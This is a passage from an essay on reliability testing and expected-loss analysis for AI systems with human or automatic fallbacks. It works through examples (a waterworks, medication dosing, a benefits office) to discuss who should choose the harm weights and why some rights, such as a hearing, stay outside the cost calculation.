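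The fallback's own reliability is easier to test, at least if the fallback is automatic. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1 time in 200, a company needs about 600 tests without a failure. For 1 time in 2,000, it needs about 6,000. A program can run 6,000 simulated tests overnight, though they prove little if the simulation is unrealistic. At 15 minutes each, the same number of human drills would take 1,500 hours, and the operators would soon know what to expect. So a company can rarely show that a human fallback meets the stricter levels, even when the fallback does meet them.

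The arithmetic is still useful despite these problems, because a designer can check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. With both fallbacks in place, the waterworks would stay within the ordinary limit of 0.01 until the AI's detected failures reached nearly seven a year. Engineers who disagree over whether the figure is one or four therefore don't need to settle it, but the works isn't ready to open if some of them think it could be 20. With the operator as the only fallback, the works would exceed the limit on any of these estimates.

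Chambers objects on more practical grounds that concentrating on numerical estimates of human error can divert engineers from finding barriers against the errors they have already identified. A team may spend a week arguing over whether an operator fails 8% or 12% of the time instead of moving a badly placed valve handle. The calculation is most useful early, while engineers can still reject a design because of it. Once the design is fixed, they are strongly tempted to adjust the inputs until it passes.

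### Who chooses the weights

Better data can't settle how bad one harm is compared with another. In the medication example, a wrong dose counts as much as 1,000 minutes of waiting, which is less than 17 hours. Many patients would say a serious overdose is far worse than that. If a wrong dose counts as a loss of 10,000 units instead, then for the patient who loses 4 units a minute, the doctor's expected loss becomes 200 + 60 + 5 = 265 and the program's becomes 500. The doctor should now go first, although the program had the lower expected loss in the table above and no fact about the doctor, the program or the delay has changed.

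The tolerable number of harmful events is a similar judgement. The figure of 0.001 for the dialysis clinic doesn't come from a calculation, and a regulator could defend 0.002 or 0.0002. The company that pays for the fallback shouldn't make this choice alone. A regulator could set the weights with the people who would bear the harm, before anyone knows which option those weights would lead to, and publish them with the break-even points. Patients who disagree with the decision could then see the judgements behind it.

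Total losses also don't show who bears them. A fallback that saves 1,000 customers a minute each but makes one frail customer wait 900 minutes longer still reduces the total wait. Calculating losses separately for each group shows the harm to frail customers, and a regulator can cap the risk to any one group.

### Rights that are not for sale

Some claims don't belong in the total. Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops 1 payment in 1,000, each wrongful stop does 500 units of harm, and each hearing takes staff time worth 1 unit. A hearing for everyone would prevent at most 0.5 units of harm per case, so an office following the formula would abolish hearings. Under the formula, the right to a hearing would also weaken every time the model improved. But the person whose payment was wrongly stopped has just as strong a claim to be heard, however accurately the office handles the other 999 cases.

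A defender of the calculation could argue, with some justification, that courts make similar ones. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. But the Court was deciding only when the claimant would get a hearing, not whether he would get one.

This suggests that lawmakers should first rule out options that are unacceptable no matter how much they save, such as ending someone's income with no chance of a hearing. The designer should then compare the expected losses of the remaining options, which still differ a great deal. For example, an office that must hold hearings can use this comparison to decide how many staff to hire, which claimants to hear first, and whether to continue payments until the hearing.
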